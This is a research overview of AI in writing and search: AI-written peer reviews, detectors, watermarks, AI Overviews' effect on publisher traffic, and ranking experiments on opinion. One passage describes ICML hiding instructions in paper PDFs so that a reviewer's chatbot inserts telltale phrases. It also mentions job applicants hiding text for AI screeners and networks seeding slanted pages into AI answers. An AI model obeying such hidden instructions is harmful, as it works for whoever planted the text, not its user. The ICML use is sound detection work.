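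*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared about 18,000 of these reviews, one classed as human and one as AI for each of 9,000 papers. The AI reviews gave a mean score of 4.43 and the human reviews 4.13, a difference of 0.30 points, or about 7%. The paper reports the difference as 10% in its text and as a full point in its abstract. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, so replacing one human review with an AI one would raise a paper's average score by less than 0.1. That could change the decision on a borderline paper, but not on most others.

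The AI and human reviews also emphasised different things. AI reviews were 136% more likely to include comments on whether others could reproduce the work, and 84% more likely to discuss whether a method would scale up. Human reviews were 58% more likely to include criticism of a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to include comments on its relevance. These are relative differences, so the 136% figure could mean that 12% of AI reviews mentioned reproducibility, compared with 5% of human reviews. GPT-4o sorted the comments into categories, and it may have sorted those from AI and human reviews differently.

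Every paper had both kinds of review, so differences between papers cannot explain the gap in scores. The gap might instead come from the reviewers, since people who let a model write their reviews may know less about the topic or be more generous anyway. The comparison also doesn't show whether AI reviews favour AI-written papers, which would be the closest parallel to the résumé experiment. To test that, researchers would have to classify the papers as well as the reviews.

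### What conferences allow

ICLR's published policy for 2026 required reviewers to disclose their use of AI, although Abdulhai and colleagues say that ICLR forbids reviewers to use it. After reports of AI-written reviews, ICLR said it would use detection tools to decide which reviews to examine. It could reject the papers of reviewers who had posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references.

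ICLR's current rules also require each reviewer to fill in an initial self-report. Using AI to do so counts as misrepresentation, as does submitting a final review that differs substantially from the self-report. Reviewers may still use a language model on the final text, though ICLR suggests they consider submitting their original words instead.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for 2026. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other allowed some uses, but according to ICML's *LLM Policy*, reviewers could not ask a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, an outline of the review or the review itself. Authors could require their paper's reviewers to follow the full ban, but then had to follow it themselves when reviewing.

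ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, in which reviewers had used AI after agreeing not to. Of the 506 reviewers involved, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting papers. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398.

ICML's organisers looked for AI-written reviews by hiding text in the submitted PDFs, not by using general AI-text detectors. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, an account by one of the researchers who oversaw the reviews, explains that the hidden text told any language model to include particular phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in the reply would include those phrases, and a person checked every flagged review. This method produces few false alarms if the phrases are unusual enough, but it misses anyone who edits them out or uses a model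 that ignores hidden instructions, so 795 is probably an undercount. Some job applicants use the same trick on employers. Kitson reports that 25% of employers in the Greenhouse survey had seen résumés with hidden text aimed at AI reviewers.

### How AI-text detectors make mistakes

Many early detectors relied on perplexity and flagged text that was unusually predictable. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers and found that, on average, they wrongly flagged more than half of the essays as AI-written. People writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple constructions, which makes their text predictable. Detectors have improved a great deal since then.

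Newer detectors learn from large collections of human and AI text, and score new texts on whatever features separate the two. Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold score above which it flags a text. A higher threshold reduces false accusations but lets more AI text through.

The share of accusations that are false also depends on how many of the texts are AI-generated. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 texts are AI-generated, and that a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. It flags 1,800 AI texts and 160 human ones, so about 8% of the flagged texts are human. If only 200 of the 10,000 texts were AI-generated, the same detector would flag 180 AI texts and 196 human ones, so about 52% of the flagged texts would be human.

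The best current detectors are much more accurate. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on more than 36,000 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram's latest version caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, also caught 97% and flagged only one human text.

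Even with zero errors in 9,687 texts, the true error rate could be about 0.03%, or one in 3,000, if the texts are a fair sample. At that rate, a detector that caught 97% of AI texts would flag 1,940 AI texts and two or three human ones in the example. But the rate could be higher for particular groups. If non-native speakers wrote only 300 of the test documents, the error rate for them could be 1% even though the test produced no errors. Desai and colleagues also left out all texts in other languages.

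Accuracy depends on which detector an employer or teacher uses. In a smaller test by Desai and colleagues, GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly judged who had written the prose 55% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was correct 94% of the time. Someone who pastes an essay into an old chatbot will get an answer that is little better than a guess, possibly with a confident explanation.

Mistakes can also fall repeatedly on the same people. If each of one person's 50 applications had an independent 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of at least one false flag would be 64%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a person's style carries over from one application to the next. Some writers may therefore be flagged repeatedly without learning why, while others never have a problem.

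False accusations can also be public. In May 2026, people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and critics mocked the magazine for relying on a chatbot. The author was later cleared of misconduct. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta used this method only a few months too early, given how well the newest models perform.

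Even a perfect detector would need a definition of AI text. Some of the collections that Desai and colleagues used count any human text that has been through a language model as AI prose. In one of them, the model typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram labels text as AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a certain amount. An applicant who asked a chatbot to correct a few commas could therefore be judged a cheat under the first definition but not under Pangram's.

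The models can often identify individual writers too. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020 that had never been public, and named a co-author of 46% of research papers published after its training ended. Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers so that reputation does not affect the scores. An AI reviewer might still recognise a well-known researcher, but the experiment did not test whether this would change its judgement.

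### Watermarks and labels

A watermark makes it possible to identify AI text without guessing from style. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to split the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half, the "favoured" tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. They should make up about 50% of ordinary text. The chance of ordinary text having 130 or more in 200 tokens is less than one in 50,000.

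Watermarks are harder to detect reliably in short texts. If 33 of 50 tokens come from the favoured half, almost the same proportion, the probability of this happening without a watermark is about one in 60. A detector that flagged such texts would produce nearly as many false alarms as the 2% detector, and many résumé summaries are not much longer than 50 tokens. Rewriting the text also weakens a watermark, and people can avoid it altogether by using a model without one, so a missing watermark does not prove that a person wrote the text. A watermark also does not show how much help the writer had, since a chatbot that corrects the grammar of a draft may watermark the whole reply.

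Labels can carry more detail, but many depend on honesty. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to describe their use of AI in a separate section of the paper. Job applicants have less reason to disclose it, because both readers and language models tend to mark down text labelled as AI. Recruiters in *Labor market signals* also valued good human letters more once they learned about AI use. If applicants are marked down for disclosing AI use and nobody can catch those who hide it, voluntary labels mostly harm honest applicants.

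People who write without AI may want to prove it. A word processor could keep a signed record of every keystroke. This would show that someone typed the text gradually, but not that they composed it, since they could have copied it from a chatbot on another screen. The record would also reveal abandoned drafts and working hours to a potential employer. ICLR's comparison of a final review with an earlier self-report is less intrusive, but somebody has to investigate the mismatches, and a recruiter with 291 applications for one job is unlikely to have time.

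## AI answers in place of search results

Someone who searches the web may now read only an AI answer based on other people's pages, whereas an employer who shortlists an applicant will usually read the application itself. Websites lose visits as a result, and recent experiments have measured how many. It is harder to find out whose writing shapes the answers, and whether machine-written pages are displacing human writing as sources.

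### From a question to an AI answer

Google first decides whether to show an AI answer. It doesn't publish its criteria, but the form of the query clearly matters. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, analysed 55,393 trending searches they sent to Google in March and April 2026. AI Overviews appeared for 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

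The software may then rewrite the query, often as several searches. "Does this rucksack last?" might become "rucksack durability test" and "most hard-wearing rucksacks". These searches match a product-testing site better than a customer's complaint about a zip, so the customer's review can drop out before any ranking begins. A retriever then looks for pages, and any source bias takes effect at this step. The system then selects short passages from those pages. It may keep the sentence about the zip and omit the paragraph about the refused refund.

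The model writes its reply from these passages and from what it learned in training. If three reviewers describe broken zips, it may summarise their complaints in one sentence that uses none of their words. The system also attaches links, but these may lead to a magazine's summary of the reviews rather than the reviews themselves. Even an author with a link can be hard to find. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) notes that a phone may show no sources until the user taps for more.

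Some AI answers use no web pages. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary search with five AI search systems on 4,706 queries. One of the five, GPT-4o set up so that it could decide when to search, typically linked to nothing. It named 249 capital cities correctly from memory, but when people were searching for the cause of the boxer Ricky Hatton's death, its answer described him as alive. Such answers bring no visits or credit to the people whose writing the model learned its facts from.

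The citations in AI Overviews also change quickly. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their searches two months later, only 18% of the cited pages appeared in both rounds, compared with 45% of the pages in ordinary results.

### How many clicks websites lose

In July 2025, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reported on 900 US adults who had let Pew track their browsing that March. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to Google search pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. They were more likely to stop browsing after a page with a summary (26%) than after a page without one (16%).

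According to PPC Land, Google said Pew's study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic". The comparison is hard to interpret because AI summaries appear mostly for questions, and people may click less after asking a question whether or not a summary appears. People made the searches in March, but Pew repeated them in April to find out which ones produced summaries, so it will have misclassified some of the pages people saw.

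Chapekis and colleagues at Pew later adjusted the same data for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits. The odds of clicking were still about half as high when an AI Overview was present. But the gap appears smaller for long questions, which are the searches most likely to get an AI answer. For a ten-word question, the model's coefficients imply that the odds are roughly a quarter lower, although that estimate is imprecise. The researchers say their data cannot establish that AI Overviews caused the difference.

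*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which more than 1,000 US adults installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group of 396 used Google as normal. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

When Google produced an AI Overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times per search, including clicks on links in the overview. People with a browser extension that hid the overview did so 0.61 times. AI Overviews therefore cut outside clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches with no outside click from 54% to 72%. The two groups barely differed on searches that produced no AI Overview, which is good evidence that the extension affected nothing else.

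Nearly all of the loss in clicks came from searches with the AI Overview at the top of the page, where clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32. These made up over 80% of the searches that produced an AI Overview. AI Overviews lower on the page made no difference to clicks, though Google may use that position for different kinds of query.

Across all searches, clicks to outside websites fell by about 15% rather than 38%, because only about 42% of the participants' searches produced an AI Overview. This drop will grow if Google shows AI answers more often. The participants were paid volunteers using Chrome on a computer, so people searching on phones may behave differently.

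### Google's case and the evidence from Wikipedia

Google argues that AI Overviews make searching easier, which could lead people to search more, and that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. In a later article on the experiment, Agarwal and Sen tested both arguments and reported a slightly larger loss of clicks, 39.8%. People who saw AI Overviews did not search more than people who didn't, and they found searching no easier. When they clicked, they spent no longer on the websites and were no less likely to leave immediately. However, two weeks may be too short for people to learn to ask Google new kinds of questions, so the experiment does not rule out a gradual rise in searching.

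*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates the effect of Google's AI Overviews from Wikipedia traffic rather than an experiment. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but had not made them standard in Germany or France by the end of that year. The study compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German and, separately, in French. After the launch, English articles lost 5.45% of their search visits relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month.

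Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite an earlier version of this study, which put the loss at about 15%. The newer estimate probably understates the effect on people who could see AI Overviews, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole drop, their search visits fell by 12% to 14%. The comparison would also include the effects of anything else that changed for English readers in those months, such as faster adoption of chatbots.

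Other sites may gain from AI Overviews. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after AI Overviews arrived. Reddit has a data agreement with Google, and AI Overviews often link to Reddit.

Industry figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. But many searches end that way even without an AI answer. In Pew's data, people didn't click on any result in 85% of visits to pages without an AI summary, although Pew counted only clicks on links from the first page of results. UCLA Anderson Review also reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but AI Overviews were available for only the last year of that period.

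### Losing visits and losing influence

A page can lose visitors and still shape what people read. In Pew's data, 1,000 showings of an AI summary led to about ten clicks on its first three links, or roughly three visits per page. But anyone who was shown the summary could have read a claim that came from one of those pages.

Whether this is a loss depends on why the author wrote. The customer with the broken zip wanted to warn other buyers, and an answer that repeats the warning still warns them even if nobody opens the review. A travel blogger who lives on advertising earns nothing from such an answer. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found display adverts on at least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited. Readers also find it harder to judge a warning when they don't know who gave it.

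A page's influence on an AI answer is harder to measure than its visits. Citations are only a rough guide, because a model can cite a page it barely used or use a page without citing it. A better test would be to remove one page from the retrieved set and check whether the answer changes. Google could run this test, but outsiders do not control which pages its model receives.

### Which sites AI answers cite

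Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery compared the links in 7,583 AI Overviews with the other links on the same results pages.

| Measure | AI Overviews | Ordinary first-page links |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the 5 most common sites | 20.0% | 47.0% |
| Links to the 100 most common sites | 57.1% | 72.3% |
| Links to social and video platforms | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Average credibility score, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

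AI Overviews relied on a small number of sites, but less heavily than ordinary search results did. More than half of the sites they cited appeared only once in 40 days.

The difference in credibility is less meaningful than it looks, because the "first page" averaged about 32 links, many of them to social platforms, and people mostly look at the first few. The first link alone was slightly more credible than the AI Overviews' sources, at 0.78 against 0.74. The scores also covered only about half of the ordinary links and 60% of the AI Overviews' links.

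AI Overviews linked to social platforms such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube less than a third as often as ordinary search results did. This difference may matter most to human writers, because these platforms hold many first-hand accounts by ordinary people, as well as spam and rumour. Someone who describes a broken zip on a forum may therefore be less likely to be cited than a company that publishes a buying guide.

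About half of the sites that AI Overviews cite are missing from the top ten ordinary search results. Kirsten and colleagues found 53% and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found 52%, even though they used different queries in different years. Kirsten and colleagues also found that 27% of cited sites were missing from the top hundred. A site can therefore rank well in ordinary search but be left out of the answer, or gain influence through the answer without ranking well.

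The subject of the query affects the sources too. Pew found that government websites made up 6% of the sources in AI summaries and 2% in ordinary results. But *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that when asked what individual US politicians were known for, AI search cited government sites less often than ordinary search did. AI search also cited more sources with medium or low credibility ratings, although only about half of the sources had ratings.

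Much less is known about how many cited pages are AI-generated. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery did not classify the pages as human-written or AI-generated. In 2025 Originality.ai, a company that sells an AI-text detector, estimated that about 10% of the pages AI Overviews cited on subjects such as health and finance were AI-generated. To tell whether AI Overviews favor AI-generated text, researchers would also need to know what share of the pages available to Google on the same subjects were AI-generated, and whether the human-written ones were equally relevant.

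### How often the cited pages support the answer

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also split the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each claim with the text of all the pages cited in the answer. It found support for 89.0% of the claims and no mention of 7.0%. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and the cited pages conflicted with one another on 1.4%. Two people checked a sample of 100 judgements and agreed with 98.

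Answers contained about 13 claims on average, so an 11% failure rate means between one and two unsupported claims per answer. These were spread unevenly, and 42% of the answers had none.

The true failure rate could be lower, because the researchers did not collect text from social and video platforms. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also counted as failures when the cited page had changed before the researchers saved it. But a claim passed if any cited page supported it, so a reader who followed the link beside the claim might still not find the evidence there.

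An unsupported claim may still be true. The audit also didn't check what the answers left out, so it provides little evidence about whether they reflect the balance of their sources.

### Writing for AI answers

Companies that once paid for better positions in Google's results now pay for mentions in AI answers. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues named this practice "generative engine optimisation" in *GEO* (2024). They tested nine ways of rewriting a page and measured how much of an AI answer's text cited the page, giving more weight to earlier sentences. Adding quotations, statistics or references raised this measure by up to about 40%, while repeating keywords did not help. In a 100-word answer, a 40% rise would increase the text citing a page from 20 words to 28.

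In the main test, GPT-3.5 wrote an answer using five pages from Google's results, so every page had already been selected. The test also usually changed only one page at a time. If all five pages added statistics, they could not all gain a larger share of the answer.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues tested such methods on more subjects in *C-SEO Bench* (2025) and found that most had little effect, or even made a page less prominent. Moving a page higher in the list the model received worked much better, and the gains shrank as more pages adopted the same method. Similarly, most of the tailored product descriptions in Allouah and colleagues' experiment with shopping agents brought no clear gain in sales. Tailoring text to the model may matter less than getting onto the shortlist and near the top of it, as website owners have always tried to do.

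Groups with a political or commercial aim can also publish many pages that repeat the same slanted claim. This is most likely to work on questions that few other pages address, because the retriever has little else to return. The AI may then state the claim in the same neutral tone as the rest of its answer. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from one pro-Russian network in 33% of its tests. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues used different questions that year and found disinformation in only about 5% of replies, mostly where reliable coverage was scarce. The risk therefore seems to depend heavily on the question.

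### Whether AI answers change opinions more than links do

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four that were neutral. Most participants' pages also had a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

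Participants then rated the product or practice on a six-point scale. Compared with people who saw only the links, those who saw a summary of the benefits rated it 0.38 points higher, and those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points lower. Both shifts are small to moderate, each about a quarter of the usual spread in people's answers. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

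The summaries contained only information already in the results, and people who saw a summary did not spend more time on the page. The shift must therefore have come from which facts the summary included and how prominently it showed them. A summary of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the subject, and people who trusted AI more were generally easier to sway.

The experiment did not compare AI writing with human writing, so a one-sided summary by a human editor might have worked just as well. Real AI Overviews are often more balanced than these summaries. The links in the experiment did not work and went to invented websites, so participants could not check the claims, and the researchers measured opinions only once, immediately afterwards. The experiment shows that a slanted AI answer can affect opinions within a few minutes, but it did not test whether deployed answers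 are slanted or whether the effect lasts.

People may also learn less from AI answers. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which people gained shallower knowledge from language models than from web searches. Researchers could use Agarwal and Sen's extension to test both effects more realistically, by hiding AI answers from a random half of users for a few weeks and then asking both groups about subjects they had searched for.

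### What regulators have asked of Google

Until 2026, a publisher could keep its pages out of AI Overviews only with controls that also affected how they appeared in ordinary search. Reuters' *Google must let UK publishers opt out of AI search* (2026) describes the first order to change this, which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority issued in June. CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) reports that publishers must be able to opt out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and Google's Discover feed without losing their place in search results. Google must also credit publishers with clear links in AI answers and let them block the use of their content for fine-tuning AI models.

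Google has nine months to comply, until about March 2027, and must then report regularly to the authority. By June 2026 it was testing the opt-out with some UK websites. It plans to offer the controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and its use of YouTube videos to train AI. In the summer of 2026, the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that replies were due on 28 August and may help decide whether the opt-out is enough.

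French publishers have applied more pressure since AI Overviews launched in France on 22 July. Daily newspapers there complained to the national competition authority in August, according to Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026). In October, five publisher groups took evidence from the French launch to the Commission. Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026) notes that the Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue. The investigation was still open at the end of October.

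Agarwal and Sen doubt that an opt-out will bring many visits back. If a magazine that tests rucksacks opts out, Google can write the answer from other sites, and that answer will still appear above the magazine's link. The magazine would also lose any visits from citations, though these made up only about 8% of clicks in the experiment. Agarwal and Sen suggest more prominent links and payment for content, but warn that large publishers could negotiate better terms than small ones.

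Opt-outs could also change which sources AI answers draw on. The magazine needs visits to its website to pay for its tests, so it has a reason to opt out. A company that sells rucksacks benefits whenever an answer repeats its claims, even if nobody visits its website. It can also have a model write those claims for almost nothing. If mainly the magazines opt out, AI answers may depend more on what sellers write.

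## How the order of results and posts affects opinions

A one-sided AI answer can change opinions by leaving out facts. A ranked list leaves every page available, but software determines which ones people see first. Since 2015, researchers have tested whether the order of search results alone changes what people think, and more recently they have tested the order of social media posts.

### Why people favour the top of a list

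Most people start at the top of a results page and don't read far down. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reviewed the evidence in a 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate. They cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine. The first result got 32.5% of the clicks, the second got 17.6%, and the first page as a whole got 91.5%.

Clicking on higher results more often is partly sensible, because the best pages often rank highest. But the last result on the first page got 2.4 times as many clicks as the first result on the second page. Those two results are adjacent in the ranking and should be about equally relevant, so most of the gap probably comes from people not opening the second page.

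People may also treat a high position as a sign of quality. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all*, suggest that people learn this habit from using search engines. They cite an estimate that about 86% of searches are for simple facts, which the top result nearly always answers correctly. Someone used to finding capital cities this way may then trust the top result on whether fracking is safe, a question on which informed people disagree. Experiments that change only the order of results measure the combined effect on what people read and how much they trust it.

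### Experiments with a mock search engine

In Epstein and Robertson's first experiment, 102 people in San Diego chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. Few knew anything about either. They stated a preference, spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine called Kadoodle, and then chose again. Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

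The researchers call their main measure vote manipulation power, or VMP:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people in the two slanted groups who, before searching, supported the candidate their ranking favoured, and x′ is the number who did so after searching. In the first experiment the number rose from 31 to 46, so the VMP was 15/31, or 48.4%.

In later experiments the researchers disguised the slant by moving one result that favoured the other candidate onto the first page.

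| Experiment | Participants | VMP | Noticed the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian election, no disguise | 102 | 48.4% | 25% |
| Same, with the fourth result swapped | 102 | 63.3% | 15% |
| Same, with the third result swapped | 102 | 36.7% | 0% |
| Third result swapped, online across the US | 2,100 | 37.1% | 8.6% |
| Indian election of 2014 | 2,150 | 10.6% | 0.5% |

In the online experiment, support for the favoured candidate rose by 25 percentage points in the Gillard group and 13 points in the Abbott group. The VMP of 37.1% is roughly the sum of these two increases, but it is easy to misread as the share of people who changed their minds. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig criticises the measure for combining the two groups, because a real search engine would not favour both candidates at once.

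After searching, 70% of the Gillard group, 54% of the control group and 33% of the Abbott group said they would vote for Gillard. Compared with the control group, the order of results therefore raised her support by 16 points in the Gillard group and lowered it by 21 points in the Abbott group. These effects are large given that participants spent an average of about five minutes on the site.

Epstein and Robertson counted people as noticing the slant only if they said something about the rankings had bothered them and then described bias in a comment. Someone who noticed the slant but didn't mind it would count as unaware. They avoided asking about bias directly because a leading question would produce false reports, and they acknowledge that they probably missed some people who noticed.

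Noticing the slant did not seem to protect people from its influence. In the online experiment, the VMP was 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed and 36.3% among the rest. Epstein and Robertson suggest that awareness may strengthen the effect, but the margin of error for those 120 people runs from 32% to 58%, so there may be no difference. The awareness figures cover only whether people noticed that the list was slanted, not whether they noticed any change in their own preferences.

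Epstein and Li used the same method on three subjects unrelated to elections: whether AI is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. They recruited 1,137 US residents and turned away anyone with strong views on the subject. The number of people who held the favoured view rose by 25.0% for AI, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for sexual orientation, a net change of about 10% to 15% of all the people shown slanted lists. The lists did nothing to hide the slant, and 38%, 50% and 29% of people, respectively, noticed it.

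Epstein worked on both the original study and this replication, so the replication is not fully independent. Its participants took part in March 2016, eight years before publication. The mock results pages had no AI answers, which now take up the top of many real results pages.

### From a mock search to a real election

The Americans in the Australian experiments had no stake in the outcome and almost no prior opinions. The Indian experiment was more realistic. During the 2014 national election, Epstein and Robertson recruited people who had not yet voted and gave them rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. Most participants knew all three candidates well, and the VMP fell to 10.6%. Zweig calculates that each ranking won its candidate only 2% to 4% of the people who saw it. The experiment had no control group, so some of them might have changed their minds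 even after seeing a neutral list.

The paper's summary nevertheless reports shifts of "20% or more". For India, the researchers raised the VMP to 19.8% by dropping 56 people who had moved away from the candidate their ranking favoured. They identified these people from their final answers, which no search company would have in advance, although they argue that a company would know whom to leave out. Removing the people a treatment failed on also makes almost any treatment look stronger. A higher figure, 80%, comes from a single subgroup, moderate Republicans in the online experiment. Zweig objects that anyone who checks enough subgroups will find a high number by chance.

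Epstein and Robertson also estimate the largest winning margin that a slanted ranking could overturn in a two-candidate race:

W = i × u × VMP

where i is the share of voters who are online and u is the share of those who are undecided. If 80% are online, 10% of them are undecided and the VMP is 25%, W is 2% of the vote. Zweig rejects the formula because VMP adds up two opposite manipulations. In an evenly split race, though, the arithmetic works. Suppose 200 undecided voters are split 100 to 100. A VMP of 25% takes the favoured candidate to 125 and leaves the rival with 75, a gap of 50, or 25% of the 200 voters. Each switch counts twice, once as a gain and once as a loss.

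The assumed VMP of 25% is the weaker part. In India, the rankings shifted an average of 3.6% of participants to the favored candidate. If the same 8% of voters were online and undecided, a shift of that size would change the margin by at most about 0.6 percentage points, which would still be enough to decide a very close election.

In *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections*, Epstein (2016) went much further, writing that Google "has already been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. The experiments cannot support this, because the researchers created the slant themselves. The claim would need evidence that Google's actual results favoured one candidate in those elections and that enough undecided voters saw them.

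Real voters also hear from campaigns, journalists and friends. They vote days or weeks after a search, whereas the participants answered within minutes, so the effect could fade by polling day. But a voter may search many times, and *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a 2025 study, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts in opinion.

### Reranking people's own feeds

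Social media feeds allow a more natural test, because people can use their own accounts. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) explains that such experiments have generally needed the platform's cooperation, which is rare. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran one without it for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), using a browser extension that intercepted each participant's "For You" feed on X and reordered the posts in about three seconds.

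The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, before the US election, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. After three days without changes, the researchers altered some people's feeds for a week. They used a classifier to find political posts and GPT-3.5 to check each one for eight features, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight, and such posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

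For one group, the software moved hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them. For a second group, the researchers added hostile posts from the feeds of participants with the same politics, so people saw 23% more. Each group had its own control group.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than the controls, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with three to four years of the long-term rise in hostility between American partisans. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be almost zero or nearly twice the estimate.

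The two shifts were about equal even though one group's exposure changed four times as much as the other's. One possible reason is that the added posts, which the researchers drew from the 100 with the highest hostility scores, were more extreme than the posts the first group missed.

People who saw more hostile posts also reported more anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, and people who saw fewer reported less. These differences had disappeared by the day after the experiment. The change in feelings towards the other party was still measurable that day, but nobody measured it again after that.

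Few participants seem to have noticed that the extension was reordering posts. When asked whether it had affected their experience of X, 74.2% said they had noticed nothing, and the rest guessed at changes the researchers had not made. The 74.2% includes the control groups, who had no reordering to notice, but the wrong guesses suggest that few people in the treated groups noticed it. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team had not removed any posts.

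*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), an earlier laboratory test, used GPT-4 to score the posts in a fixed feed. The average score for partisan animosity was 74.8 among people who saw the posts ranked by engagement and 69.3 among people whose feed had the hostile posts lower down. A manually downranked feed produced a similar average of 69.0. A language model can therefore apply a ranking rule that changes how people feel about their opponents. The researchers chose this rule for that purpose, and it did not depend on who or what wrote the posts.

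### Why other feed experiments found different effects

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for about three months. People used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest an explanation. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active US users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Some participants had to switch the algorithm off, as in the Meta experiment, while others had to switch it on.

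Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of those who were switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on their political views. Neither switch changed party allegiance or feelings towards the parties.

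| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Feelings about parties | Views on issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Algorithm off | About 3 months | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | No detectable effect | More conservative |
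| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added | 1 week | Shifts of 2 to 2.5 degrees | Not reported |

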